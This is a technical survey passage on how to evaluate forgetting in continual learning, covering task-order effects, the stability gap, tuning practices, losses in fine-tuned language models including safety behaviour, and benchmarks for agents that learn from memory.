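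Cacioli recommends at least three runs per question, and Harmon and colleagues used at least three. Three runs are enough to estimate the overall noise, but not to judge single questions. If a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly both before and after an update, there is a 1 in 64 chance that it will get three right answers before and three wrong ones after. Among 200 such questions, about three would change this way by chance. A practical compromise is to run the whole test a few times, then repeat only the questions that seem to have been lost, using fresh runs of both models. The fresh runs should be the basis for judging these questions, because the questions were selected partly for the old model's good luck and the new model's bad luck in the first runs.

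When a paired test uses repeated runs, it is safest to average each model's runs on each question first and then test the differences between the two models. Ten runs on 1,000 questions then give 1,000 differences to test. The 10,000 results for each model are not independent observations, because a question that is hard on one run is usually hard on the next.

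## How task order, timing and tuning change the result

Before calculating any average, evaluators decide the order of the tasks, whether to test the model halfway through training, whether to tell it which task a question belongs to, and whether to choose the training settings on the same tasks that produce the final score. These decisions can affect the result more than the choice of training method. Running a test several times shows how much the model's answers vary by chance, but not how these decisions change the scores.

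### All 90 orders of six classes

One hundred classes can be divided into a sequence of ten tasks, each with ten classes, in about 10^92 ways, so nobody can test every order. In *The Lie of the Average*, Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a problem small enough to test completely, with six classes in three tasks of two, which gives 6!/(2!)³ = 90 orders. They trained a dozen methods in the class-incremental setting, separately on six classes from CIFAR-100 and six from ImageNet-R (artworks and other renditions of ImageNet objects), and recorded the average accuracy after the third task.

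The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy, in percent, for five of the methods. The last two columns are for two ways of picking only three task orders.

| Method and data | All 90 orders | Three random orders | Three orders chosen by EDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanPAC, CIFAR-100 | 98.5–98.8 | 98.7–98.8 | 98.7–98.8 |
| L2P, CIFAR-100 | 71.8–92.5 | 83.8–87.3 | 72.8–92.0 |
| EWC, CIFAR-100 | 12.5–39.0 | 26.2–27.5 | 12.5–28.2 |
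| DER, CIFAR-100 | 16.8–45.5 | 24.2–34.2 | 26.4–41.3 |
| CODA-Prompt, ImageNet-R | 18.7–57.8 | 39.0–43.9 | 21.9–45.5 |

RanPAC, L2P and CODA-Prompt start from a pretrained network, unlike EWC and DER. (This DER enlarges the network for each task and is unrelated to DER++.) Lai and colleagues put the gap between the easiest and hardest task order at up to 20 points, using a method called Hide-Prompt as their example. Some gaps in their results are much larger, up to 39 points for CODA-Prompt on ImageNet-R, but the order makes almost no difference for RanPAC on CIFAR-100.

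These gaps depend on both the order of the tasks and which classes the network learns together, because the 90 orders consist of 15 ways of pairing the six classes, each in six orders. If the tasks are fixed and only their order is uncertain, the gaps can be smaller.

### Why three random orders mislead

Most papers on class-incremental learning test three to five random orders and report the mean and standard deviation. Three orders are very unlikely to include the extremes. If the results follow a bell curve, those from three random orders span about 1.7 standard deviations on average, while those from 90 span about 5. Treating the best and worst of three as the limits would therefore capture only about a third of the range across 90 orders.

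Testing only a few task orders can reverse a comparison between methods. On CIFAR-100, the worst accuracy across three random orders was 26.2% for EWC and 24.2% for DER, which makes EWC look safer. Across all 90 orders, however, EWC's worst accuracy was lower than DER's, at 12.5% compared with 16.8%.

The estimated standard deviation is also too low. Lai and colleagues define the usual practice as dividing the sum of squared deviations by three, the number of task orders, rather than two. If the results are normally distributed, this makes the estimate about 28% too low on average.

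They also say that random orders tend to overestimate the mean, but this cannot be true in general, because the mean of a random sample is right on average. Their experiments used only three random orders per data set, from the seeds 0, 42 and 1993, which are common in the literature. Another three orders might have underestimated the mean. Papers that reuse these seeds with the same code will also repeat the same error.

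Lai and colleagues calculate that it would take about 20,000 random orders to estimate the mean for 100 classes to within 10 points. This number is far too high, because their proof allows for an error in each of the 10^92 orders, although there is only one mean to estimate. Without that step, the same inequality gives 185 orders at 95% confidence, whatever the distribution. If the standard deviation is 5 points, even three orders will usually give a mean within 6 points of the true one. The serious weakness of using three random orders is that they miss the best and worst results.

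### Choosing easy and hard orders on purpose

EDGE, the method Lai and colleagues propose, also uses three orders, but only one is random. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, converts each class name into a list of numbers, and EDGE compares these lists to estimate how similar two classes are. It then scores an order by the similarity between classes in neighbouring tasks.

EDGE makes the hard order by putting similar classes, such as apples and pears, into the same task and then arranging the tasks so that neighbours are as different as possible. It makes the easy order by spreading similar classes over different tasks and putting the most similar tasks next to each other. The reasoning is that a network has to change its weights more when the next task is very different. For most of the methods, accuracy over the 90 orders rose with this similarity score.

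To measure the benefit, Lai and colleagues fitted a bell curve to each set of three results and calculated its distance from the true distribution. One of their measures, the Wasserstein distance, is the average amount the accuracies would have to shift to turn one distribution into the other. EDGE was closer than the three random orders in 19 of 23 combinations of method and data, equally close in three, and further away in one (L2P on ImageNet-R). The average distance over all 23 was 2.8 points for the random orders and 1.6 for EDGE.

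This comparison again relies on one draw of random orders per data set. Since all 90 results were available, averaging over many random triples would have been fairer. EDGE's results are also far from some of the true extremes. Its best result for EWC on CIFAR-100 was 28.2%, while the true maximum was 39.0%, and its worst result for DER was further from the true minimum than the worst result from the random orders.

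The standard deviation from EDGE is hard to interpret because two of its three orders are meant to be unusual. If EDGE worked perfectly and found results 2.5 standard deviations above and below the mean, with the random order's result in the middle, the standard deviation of the three would be about twice the true value. Reporting the easy and hard results themselves is more informative.

The bell curve is an assumption, which Lai and colleagues tested only after a Box-Cox transformation. This raises the accuracies to whichever power makes them look most like a bell curve. A power of 1 would leave the shape unchanged, but L2P on CIFAR-100 needed a power of 11.9 and another method needed −13.0. The untransformed results for these two methods must be quite lopsided, so a mean and standard deviation describe them poorly. RanPAC and EASE, two of the most stable methods, produced too few different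 results to run the test.

### Task order in language models

*TRACE* (2026) presents a method for fine-tuning language models on one task after another, and tests it on LLaMA3-8B with mathematics, medicine and programming in all six orders. The average score ranged from 53.0 to 62.3 depending on the order. That nine-point difference is large enough to hide a real improvement or be mistaken for one, although the paper calls the result robust because every order beat the baseline.

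Testing several task orders helps less if the orders are too alike. *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026) uses three orders of eight tasks, all ending with Python code completion. Because no training follows the last task, the results don't measure how well the models retain Python code completion after learning other tasks, or how well they would score on another task if it came last.

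It is best to compare methods by running them on the same task orders and taking the difference between their scores on each order, as in a paired test on single questions. *MedCL-Bench* (2026) does this with eight orders of biomedical tasks. GEM had about the same mean as the two best methods, but its results varied more with the order. The benchmark uses a sign-flip test, which calculates how often differences this large would arise if the sign of each one were random. With eight orders, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2⁸ = 0.008. With three it is 2/2³ = 0.25, so three orders are too few for this test to establish that one method is better than another.

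Task order can also improve one measure while worsening another. *CL²GEC* (2025) trained language models to correct Chinese grammar in one academic field after another. For the Qwen model, ordering the fields by similarity generally improved the average score but often made backward transfer worse. With replay, for example, backward transfer fell from −0.65 to −4.17. The effect on backward transfer differed for LLaMA.

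Knowing how task order, timing and tuning change the result is most useful for choosing a training method for future updates. For a decision about whether to release one particular update, the order of past tasks is already settled, and the resulting model's performance matters most.

### The drop just after a new task begins

An accuracy matrix normally has one row per task, so it doesn't show how accuracy changes while the network is learning a task. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) tested networks after every training step. Accuracy on old tasks fell sharply within the first steps on a new task and then recovered, partly or completely. They call this temporary drop the stability gap.

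They propose two measures to capture it. Minimum accuracy takes the lowest accuracy on each old task at any time since the network finished learning it, and averages these values over the old tasks. Worst-case accuracy adds the newest task. After k tasks,

worst-case accuracy = (accuracy on task k) / k + (1 − 1/k) × minimum accuracy.

Suppose that in the three-task example, accuracy on task 1 had dropped to 40 at some point during later training and accuracy on task 2 to 30. Minimum accuracy would be (40 + 30) / 2 = 35, and worst-case accuracy 84/3 + (2/3) × 35 = 51.3. Average accuracy would still be 76.0. The two low points need not occur at the same time, so the network may never have been as bad as 51.3 overall. (Minimum accuracy is about the worst moment for each task, unlike a rule that rejects an update because of its worst task.)

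The difference was extreme in an experiment with 100 classes of photographs split into 20 tasks, where the network replayed stored examples of the old classes. Final average accuracy was 32.9%, but minimum accuracy was 0.5% and worst-case accuracy was 4.1%. The formula for worst-case accuracy gives about 72% on the newest task, so the old tasks must have averaged about 31% at the end, although the network had lost almost all of its accuracy on each of them at some point.

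The minimum accuracy measured also depends on how often the network is tested. It was 1.4% with tests every 10 steps, 3.1% with tests every 100 steps, and 3.6% with tests every 1,000 steps. Less frequent tests miss the point where accuracy is lowest. Frequent tests have a smaller problem, because the lowest of many noisy results is low partly by chance. Minimum accuracies are therefore comparable only if the tests were equally frequent.

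The gap between final average accuracy and minimum accuracy grows when tasks differ more. De Lange and colleagues trained networks on three sets of handwritten digits, each rotated further than the one before. Increasing the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees lowered final average accuracy by 6.6 points and minimum accuracy by 25.1 points, from 94.3% to 69.2%.

For networks that start with low accuracy, *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) divides the largest drop in accuracy by the accuracy just before the new task. This is similar to the normalised forgetting score for robots.

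### Why protection comes too late

De Lange and colleagues explain the gap by splitting each training step into a part that learns the new task and a part that preserves performance on the old ones. With replay, the network has just learned the old examples, so its errors on them are small and produce almost no correction. Errors on the new task are large, so they determine most of the change in the first steps. Performance on the old examples then worsens until the errors on them are large enough to correct the network, and it relearns them.

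Other methods have the same problem. EWC penalises movement away from the old weights, but this penalty is zero before the first step because nothing has moved yet. Distillation compares the new network's outputs with the old network's, which are identical at the start. GEM had a larger stability gap than ordinary replay on Split MNIST, even though it should be less affected because it blocks steps that would harm old tasks, however small the errors on those tasks are. De Lange and colleagues could only partly explain this result.

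*Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) found that performance on old tasks dropped even when the network replayed all the old data. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the same drop in four algorithms that learn by trial and error. For two of them, networks all along the straight line between the old and new weights performed well on the first task, so training could have avoided the drop by following that line. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) made the drop much smaller by introducing the new task gradually, raising the weight of the new examples from zero over many steps.

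### Temporary drops in large models

Language models show similar drops. In *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with three billion weights on 50 billion tokens of medical text. Its accuracy on medical questions fell during the first 5 billion tokens and then rose above the starting level. Scores on common-sense questions also fell and then recovered. The model still got steadily better at predicting medical text, so someone watching only that measure would have missed the drop.

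Guo and colleagues suspect that the model temporarily lost some of its ability to follow instructions, though their evidence is indirect. They tested the model only every 5 billion tokens, too rarely to compare their results with the step-by-step curves of De Lange and colleagues.

Part of the drop may come from raising the learning rate rather than from the new data. Pretraining usually ends with a very low learning rate, which engineers raise again for further training. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) found that this alone raised the loss by up to 0.1 when the model continued training on the same data. With new data, the loss on the old data rose by up to 0.35, so more than a quarter of that rise could come from the learning rate. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, the stability gap in continual pretraining still lacks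 a good theoretical explanation.

According to *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (2025), loss on the original data can keep rising throughout the new training, rise and then partly recover, or end up lower than before. Full recovery is more likely if the new data resemble the old or the model's original training was short. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) describes a model that had been trained many times on the same worked solutions. In a stress test, the model was trained further on answers without working, and its accuracy fell from 61.7% to 45.1% after two weight updates and to 3.1% after twenty.

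Preventing the early drop in accuracy may not prevent lasting forgetting. *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied three speech-recognition models that had learned Mandarin and were now learning five Chinese dialects. At a medium learning rate, errors in both Mandarin and the dialects rose sharply within the first few of 391 training steps. Two of the models then recovered quickly, but their Mandarin stayed somewhat worse than before. When the researchers repeated the training for these two models with modified early steps that avoided the collapse, Mandarin still deteriorated later, towards the level of the first run.

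Whether the drop matters depends on how people use the model. If engineers train a copy and release it only when training is finished, users never encounter the low point, so only the final scores matter. A robot or recommendation system that learns while in use will perform worse for its users during the drop. De Lange and colleagues add that someone who controls the incoming data could trigger such drops deliberately. Even for models trained offline, a very short update may end before the model recovers, so it is worth testing at several points before concluding that a skill is lost.

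### Telling the model which task it faces

The Split MNIST results of van de Ven and colleagues showed how much plain training depends on knowing the task. In 2018, Chaudhry and colleagues made the same comparison for methods designed to prevent forgetting, in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*. Their results are now mainly of historical interest. Final average accuracy, in percent, was:

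| Method | Split MNIST, task known | Split MNIST, task unknown | CIFAR-100, task known | CIFAR-100, task unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 90.3 | 38.0 | 44.4 | 10.2 |
| EWC (a more efficient version) | 99.3 | 55.8 | 72.8 | 23.1 |
| Path Integral | 99.3 | 57.6 | 73.2 | 22.8 |

When told which task each digit came from, both protective methods reached 99.3% with almost no forgetting. Chaudhry and colleagues remark that this gives the impression that the problem is solved. Without that information, both methods lost over 40 points, partly because they had more wrong answers to choose from. If each task had only one class, naming the task would reveal the answer.

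A forgetting score may not reveal the difference between knowing the task and not knowing it. For plain training on CIFAR-100, the forgetting measure was 0.36 in both settings, although final accuracy differed by 34 points. Adding nine tenths of the forgetting measure to average accuracy gives the mean of the best accuracies on the ten tasks (using final accuracy for the last task). This mean was about 77% with the task known and 43% without, so the network in the harder setting had much less accuracy to lose.

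The test should give a model only the information it will have in use. If an app's users select a language before speaking, the test can fairly tell the model which language they chose. For a chatbot, the evaluator should check that the test prompts do not identify the task more clearly than users' own prompts would.

A task's contents can also provide hints. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LibContinual*, note that most benchmarks fill each task with related classes, and propose mixing classes from different domains within each task. They also question the common practices of letting the network go over each task's data many times and counting stored images and stored features differently when limiting memory. Many methods did significantly worse under stricter rules.

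### Tuning on the sequence used for scoring

To choose settings such as the learning rate or the strength of EWC's penalty, researchers usually train on the whole sequence many times with different settings, pick the best, and report its score on the same sequence. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) objects that this breaks the basic rule of continual learning, because it uses data from all the tasks before the model supposedly first encounters them. *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (2021) found that many studies still tuned this way.

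The procedure can inflate scores through luck and by fitting the settings to one task sequence. If someone tries 30 equally good settings, each with a true accuracy of 60% and random variation of one point, the best will score about 62% on average. Using separate test images removes the part of this gain that came from luck with the validation images. But the chosen settings will still suit this particular sequence, including its length, order and task difficulty, none of which would be known in advance in real use.

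In their paper on A-GEM, Chaudhry and colleagues proposed tuning on separate tasks. They chose the settings using three of 20 tasks, with as many runs as they liked. They then reset the network, trained it on the other 17 tasks, showing it each example only once, and reported results only for those 17. This is a clear improvement, but it assumes that the tuning tasks resemble the later ones. Three tasks may also be too few to show whether a penalty will become too restrictive after 17.

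Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, tuned each method on one data set and evaluated it on another with the same number of tasks and classes. For each method, they tried 30 random combinations of settings on the first data set, each with five class orders. They then applied the best combination to the second data set, again with five orders. In total, they ran more than 8,000 experiments on class-incremental learning.

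Newer methods mostly did better than older ones on the data used for tuning, as their papers had reported, but much of this progress disappeared on new data. In one comparison with ten tasks of ten ImageNet classes each, two recent methods, FOSTER and MEMO, did significantly worse than the older WA, BiC and PODNet. Training with a third recent method, BEEF, failed for some random seeds. The older DER remained the best in most tests, although it needs more weights with every task. Among methods that start from a pretrained network, the newer EASE often did worse than RanPAC, which did badly on some data that differed a lot from the tuning data.

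Cha and Cho conclude that the usual procedure has greatly overestimated these methods. Their results could also mean that the best settings differ between data sets, so that a good method looks bad with settings chosen on another data set. Either way, a method that works only with the right settings is risky for someone who cannot tune on future tasks.

A team preparing a single update can train 30 versions on the actual data and release the best one, so tuning on those tasks is legitimate. To get an unbiased estimate of that version's accuracy on old and new tasks, the team only needs test questions that it did not use to choose among the 30.

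## Choosing the old tasks for language models and agents

An accuracy matrix can cover every old task of a network that learned ten sets of photographs. A pretrained language model has no complete list of old tasks, because nobody decided in advance which abilities it would pick up from its training text. Evaluators therefore have to choose a sample of abilities to test after an update, and they will miss any forgetting outside that sample.

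A small sample of old tasks can miss much of the damage from an update. If an update ruins one ability in twenty and an evaluator tests 12 abilities picked at random, there is a 54% chance that all 12 are intact (0.95 to the power of 12). With 100 abilities, the chance is 0.6%. In practice, evaluators mostly use popular benchmarks rather than random samples, and developers often watch the same benchmarks during training, so the tested abilities may well survive better than the rest.

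### The cost of testing broadly

*Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era* (Kanan, Mundt and colleagues) describes an October 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl on continual learning in large pretrained models. One working group concluded that retesting everything after an update is often infeasible. Broad benchmarks are extremely expensive to run and still cover only a small part of what such a model can do. Another group noted that testing can easily cost more than the fine-tuning itself. This cost recurs with each update, which is a particular problem for models updated as often as every week.

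With a fixed number of questions, testing more abilities makes the measurement of each one less precise. If the flip rate is 9%, dividing 10,000 questions evenly among ten abilities gives a standard error of about 0.95 points for the change in accuracy on each. With 100 abilities, the standard error rises to 3 points, and two or three abilities would seem to fall by 6 points or more through luck alone. A reasonable compromise is to test many abilities with few questions each and then use fresh questions to retest those that seem to have declined, although this will still miss small losses.

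The researchers at Dagstuhl suggested smaller but equally broad test sets, and methods that infer forgetting from changes in a model's weights or internal representations. Such changes might show where to test, but they cannot replace testing, because Kim and colleagues found with their probes that internal changes and wrong answers do not always occur together.

Testing only abilities close to the new task would also take less work, but two talks in the seminar report suggest that this is risky. Joost van de Weijer described image generators that forgot even after very small updates, and the losses could affect any part of what they had learned. Bartlomiej Twardowski found that removing one concept from a model can significantly affect others that seem unrelated. Tinne Tuytelaars's observation that networks forget first what they learned most slowly is a more useful guide, but evaluators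 can use it only if they have records of the original training.

### A general average beside the trained tasks

Many papers report two averages, one over the tasks the model trained on in sequence and one over abilities it had before that training. The sequence is often the TRACE benchmark, which is unrelated to the 2026 training method of the same name. Its eight tasks include classifying central bank statements, summarising meetings, completing Python code and simplifying German news.

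*FGGM* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports both averages for a 1.5-billion-weight version of the language model Qwen2. The general average covers six benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), BBH (difficult reasoning tasks), TyDiQA (questions in several languages), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), PIQA (everyday physical common sense) and GSM8K (school maths problems). The FGGM method estimates how strongly each group of weights affects the loss on the new task, then trains only the most influential 30%. MIGU, an older method, selects weights by the size of the outputs they produce.

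| Training on the TRACE sequence | General average | TRACE average |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.5 | 31.2 |
| Plain sequential training | 50.9 | 49.2 |
| EWC | 50.8 | 49.7 |
| LoRA | 49.5 | 43.0 |
| MIGU | 55.2 | 44.1 |
| FGGM | 55.8 | 46.0 |
| Replay of stored examples | 53.7 | 51.6 |

The paper's summary reports that FGGM has a 9.6% relative improvement over plain training on general abilities and a 4.4% improvement over MIGU on TRACE. Both figures are correct, but they use different baselines. Compared with plain training, FGGM is 4.9 points better on the general average and 3.2 points worse on TRACE, so which model is better depends on how much weight each average gets.

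Tan and colleagues chose 30% to match MIGU. When they used FGGM to train half the weights, it scored 53.8 and 49.6, slightly better on TRACE than plain training and clearly better on general abilities. Replay did about as well on general abilities and two points better on TRACE, but it needs old data, which a team may not be allowed to keep.

MIGU, FGGM and replay all finished with a higher general average than the original model, but they may still have caused some forgetting. The sequence includes science questions and arithmetic, which may have raised some of the six scores and hidden losses in the others. Plain training lowered the general average by only 1.6 points, but that could be a fall of more than 9 points on one benchmark with no change on the other five.

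By the formula that Tan and colleagues give, the TRACE average is the mean of the running averages after each task, which is average incremental accuracy. With eight tasks, the first gets 34% of the weight and the last gets under 2%. For the tasks that generate text, the scores measure how closely the output resembles a reference answer, rather than accuracy.

### What released models lost and gained

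Harmon and colleagues tested their nearly 30 pairs of models on a much wider sample of abilities. They used 12 benchmarks, divided into almost 100 subject areas, which they grouped into broad categories.

The table gives results for seven of the updated models. Each cell shows the percentage of questions lost, then the percentage gained, both corrected for lucky guesses using the same method as Harmon and colleagues. Instruction tuning teaches a model to respond to requests, and reasoning training teaches it to write out its thinking before answering.

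| Further training | Updated model | All | Culture | Knowledge | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining, on code | Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 7.6 / 6.2 | 10.9 / 10.0 | 6.0 / 5.4 | 7.4 / 3.2 |
| More pretraining, on maths | Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 12.9 / 6.3 | 17.8 / 6.9 | 9.8 / 9.9 | 7.5 / 4.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 Instruct 7B | 8.2 / 11.0 | 16.5 / 5.2 | 15.0 / 7.5 | 4.2 / 19.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B | 10.8 / 11.4 | 25.3 / 3.9 | 20.6 / 10.8 | 7.3 / 19.3 |
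| Reasoning training of a base model | QwQ 32B | 5.4 / 10.3 | 15.7 / 2.9 | 13.2 / 9.0 | 1.5 / 22.5 |
| Reasoning training on little data | LIMO 32B | 2.6 / 6.2 | 3.7 / 7.5 | 2.0 / 11.1 | 1.3 / 9.6 |
| Large-scale training on maths | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8 / 4.2 | 49.9 / 0.5 | 33.8 / 2.8 | 17.1 / 6.9 |

Instruction tuning and reasoning training of base models produced large gains in maths and their largest losses in culture and knowledge. For Llama 3.1, the overall figures of 10.8 and 11.4 nearly cancel out, so a single average would show almost no change, although the model lost a quarter of the culture questions. More pretraining on code or maths brought smaller gains, and the model with more maths pretraining lost more maths questions than it gained.

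Some of the losses are noise. INTELLECT-2, another model in the study, lost 1.3% of its answers and gained 1.4%. Harmon and colleagues suspect that training barely changed this model, so its figures give a rough idea of the noise for an accurate model with 32 billion weights. Smaller models guess more, so their noise is probably higher.

The category names describe their questions poorly. "Culture" has only two BBH tasks, one about whether sentences about sport are plausible and one about recommending films, so the finding that instruction tuning damages cultural knowledge is based on very narrow evidence. "Knowledge" includes general-knowledge questions, but also counting objects and answering questions about short stories. Harmon and colleagues also grouped the tests so that those in one category showed similar patterns of forgetting and improvement, which exaggerates the differences between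 categories.

Larger models forgot somewhat less. In the code series, the version with 3 billion weights lost 6.8% of its answers and the version with 32 billion lost 6.4%, which is nearly the same. As a share of each model's earlier knowledge, the losses were 13% and 9% by the study's estimate.

### Why earlier studies found more forgetting

Harmon and colleagues found far less forgetting than most earlier studies of fine-tuned language models, even though their measure counts losses that an average would hide. One study they review, by Luo and others, found that accuracy on MMLU fell by about 10% when models trained on one task after another.

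Harmon and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models were trained. Continual learning experiments usually train a model on a series of narrow tasks, whereas developers of widely used models tend to mix many kinds of data. The study's results fit this explanation. The OpenThinker models, which were trained on a broad mixture, mostly had low to moderate losses, while models trained mainly on code or maths lost much more. However, the comparison is not controlled, because these models also differ in size, quality and starting point.

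Selection probably contributes too. Developers test their models before release and discard versions that have become noticeably worse, so studies of released models exclude the worst updates. The 5% to 10% losses typical of well-known models are therefore a poor guide for a small team that fine-tunes a model on one narrow data set. OpenMath2, which lost more than half of the original model's knowledge, may be a better warning.

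### Lost knowledge or an answer in the wrong form

Even the OpenMath2 figure may overstate how much knowledge was lost. Harmon and colleagues told the models to finish with the word "Answer" and a letter, so a model that ignores this instruction is marked wrong even if it knows the right option.

The researchers read individual answers and found many such failures. Some models trained on code reasoning gave a number instead of the requested letter when the options contained numbers, and others put the answer inside Python code. Qwen2.5 Math Instruct, which lost 21.4% of its answers overall, sometimes produced random text in several languages. When the researchers averaged the weights of one reasoning model with those of its predecessor, the resulting model often repeated words without reaching an answer.

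The models with more pretraining on code seemed to have forgotten a great deal when prompted in the style of a chat. Measured forgetting was much lower when the prompt included a few worked examples that demonstrated the format. Sensitivity to the prompt can also inflate measured gains. Tests underestimate base models' knowledge unless the prompts are carefully written, so Harmon and colleagues attribute much of the improvement after instruction tuning and reasoning training to better instruction following.

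Evaluators can separate the two problems by recording each answer as right, wrong or unreadable. Suppose accuracy falls from 70% to 55%, and 12% of the new answers are unreadable. Accuracy among the readable answers is 55/88, or 62.5%. If the model would have got the unreadable ones right at the same rate, half of the 15-point fall comes from the form of the answers and half from their content. This is a rough estimate, because unreadable answers may be more common on questions the model would have got wrong anyway. Repeating the test with worked examples in the prompt gives a second check.

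A customer whose software requires a single letter cannot use a paragraph of Python, but briefly training the model on the format may fix this.

### Safety behaviour as an old ability

Refusing harmful requests is also an old ability. Developers train models to do it, and further training for an unrelated purpose can weaken it. The six benchmarks in Tan and colleagues' general average do not test refusal, so that average could rise while the model refuses fewer harmful requests.

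In a 2024 study that Harmon and colleagues cite, Li and Lee continued to pretrain models that had already had safety training, and the behaviour this training had produced deteriorated notably. Harmon and colleagues also test safety and truthfulness, with multiple-choice questions about moral judgement, common falsehoods and harmful content. OpenMath2 lost 19.5% of these answers and gained 4.0%. Two models trained on code reasoning lost 14.2% and 12.3%, and gained 8.6% and 6.8%. LIMO, whose reasoning training used little data, lost only 2.9% and gained 5.0%.

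These figures show that narrow training can lower scores on safety questions, but they do not measure refusals. Some of the losses probably come from answers in the wrong format. More importantly, a model can recognise the harmful option in a multiple-choice question and still help a user who asks for something harmful, so refusals need a separate test.

A test of whether a model still refuses harmful requests should give the same requests to the old and new models and count those that only the new model answers. It also needs harmless requests that look similar, since a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. As with facts, a new refusal does not make up for a lost one, so a model that now refuses to help forge a cheque is no safer if it has also started explaining how to make a poison.

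The number of requests matters because even rare failures can be serious. If a model refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence.

### Systems that learn while in use

Some systems change without further training. An agent, a language model that carries out a task in steps by running commands or using other tools, can keep notes on earlier tasks and consult them later. Its weights stay the same, but its performance may improve or deteriorate as the notes accumulate. Outdated or irrelevant notes can mislead the agent on tasks it could do before.

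Tests of such agents have to separate what the agents learned during the test from what they could already do. Asawa (2026) points out in the talk *Beyond Static Intelligence* that a strong model can get a higher total score than a weaker one without learning anything. A rising score doesn't prove learning either, since the later tasks may be easier.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, deal with this by running each system twice on the same sequence. In one run it keeps its experience, and in the other its memory is wiped after every task. If r(t) is the score on task t with experience and s(t) the score without, the gain is

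g(t) = r(t) − s(t).

The difficulty of a task affects both scores, so subtracting removes most of its influence. To combine sequences with different scales, the researchers divide the mean gain by the most that the system could have gained:

normalised gain = (mean r − mean s) / (maximum score − mean s).

Suppose the maximum score is 1. System A improves from 0.2 without experience to 0.4 with it, and system B from 0.5 to 0.6. Their normalised gains are 0.2/0.8 = 25% and 0.1/0.5 = 20%. A learned more, but B is still the better system to use because its final score is higher. The benchmark therefore also reports a normalised reward, which measures every system against the same baseline, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 without experience.

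Normalised gain weights losses more heavily than improvements. It cannot exceed 100%, but a system that falls from 0.9 to 0.8 gets −100%. The benchmark limits this problem by including only tasks where systems start well below the maximum.

The benchmark has six sequences with 301 tasks in total, ranging from repairing software to playing poker against an opponent with exploitable habits. In one sequence, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The database has cryptic column names and stores some prices in cents and others in dollars, depending on the product. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it leaves unused. An agent that remembers the layout needs fewer queries. Halfway through, the database changes, and the agent has to detect that some of what it learned is out of date.

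### Results on Continual Learning Bench

Asawa and colleagues published results for 12 systems on *Continual Learning Bench* in June 2026. By late November, the leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark, showed somewhat different figures for the same 12. The table gives eight of them, in percent. "Full history" means the model keeps all its earlier work in its context, the text available to it while answering. The notepad lets the model keep its own notes. Mem0 and ACE are dedicated memory systems, and Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent.

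| System and model | Gain, June | Gain, November | Reward, June | Reward, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 24.1 | 22.3 | 19.6 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 | 24.1 | 19.0 | 18.5 |
| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 20.2 | 22.4 | 15.1 | 14.8 |
| Full history, Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 10.2 | 18.3 |
| Full history, GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 18.9 | 20.1 | 18.9 |
| Notepad, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 3.5 | 13.2 |
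| Notepad, GPT-5.4 | 7.8 | 15.6 | 8.0 | 10.4 |
| ACE, GPT-5.4 | 8.6 | 7.7 | 4.6 | 6.6 |

The best systems achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. None of the models is newer than April 2026, so the results do not cover the strongest current ones, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history in context works better than dedicated memory systems. This is clearly true of ACE, which was also the most expensive system at about $63 per run. It is doubtful for Mem0, which with GPT-5.4 had practically the same gain as the full history in June and a larger one in November. The uncertainty is also large, at ±9.1 points for the full history with GPT-5.4 in June. The sequences contain only 12 to 120 tasks each, and they acknowledge that longer ones might expose the limits of keeping everything in context.

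The best system in June had an average gain of 25.4%, but most of it came from three of the six sequences. The system learned clearly in sales forecasting and in monitoring radio signals. It also had a gain on the database questions, though much of that arose because the version without memory often scored zero. It learned almost nothing on poker, software repair and medical cohort studies.

The researchers also split each gain into stability and plasticity. Stability is the gain on the first task after the environment changes, when only older experience can help, and plasticity is the gain on the tasks that follow. GPT-5.4 with its full history had almost no stability, so nearly all its gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. Stability in this sense measures how useful old knowledge is in new conditions. It does not show whether the system can still do everything it could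 before the sequence began.

Asawa describes one failure of each kind. In sales forecasting, an agent lowered its forecast because it took feedback to mean that the figure was too high. When the next feedback seemed to show that the new forecast was too low, the agent returned to its original figure instead of choosing one in between. In the cohort studies, an agent with a notepad dismissed relevant definitions because it wrongly attributed them to another study.

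### Whether earlier tasks can help with later ones

A sequence of tasks can show learning only if the earlier ones teach something useful for the later ones. Asawa gives the example of a string of competition maths problems. Solving one may not help with the next, so a system with an excellent memory could have a gain of zero.

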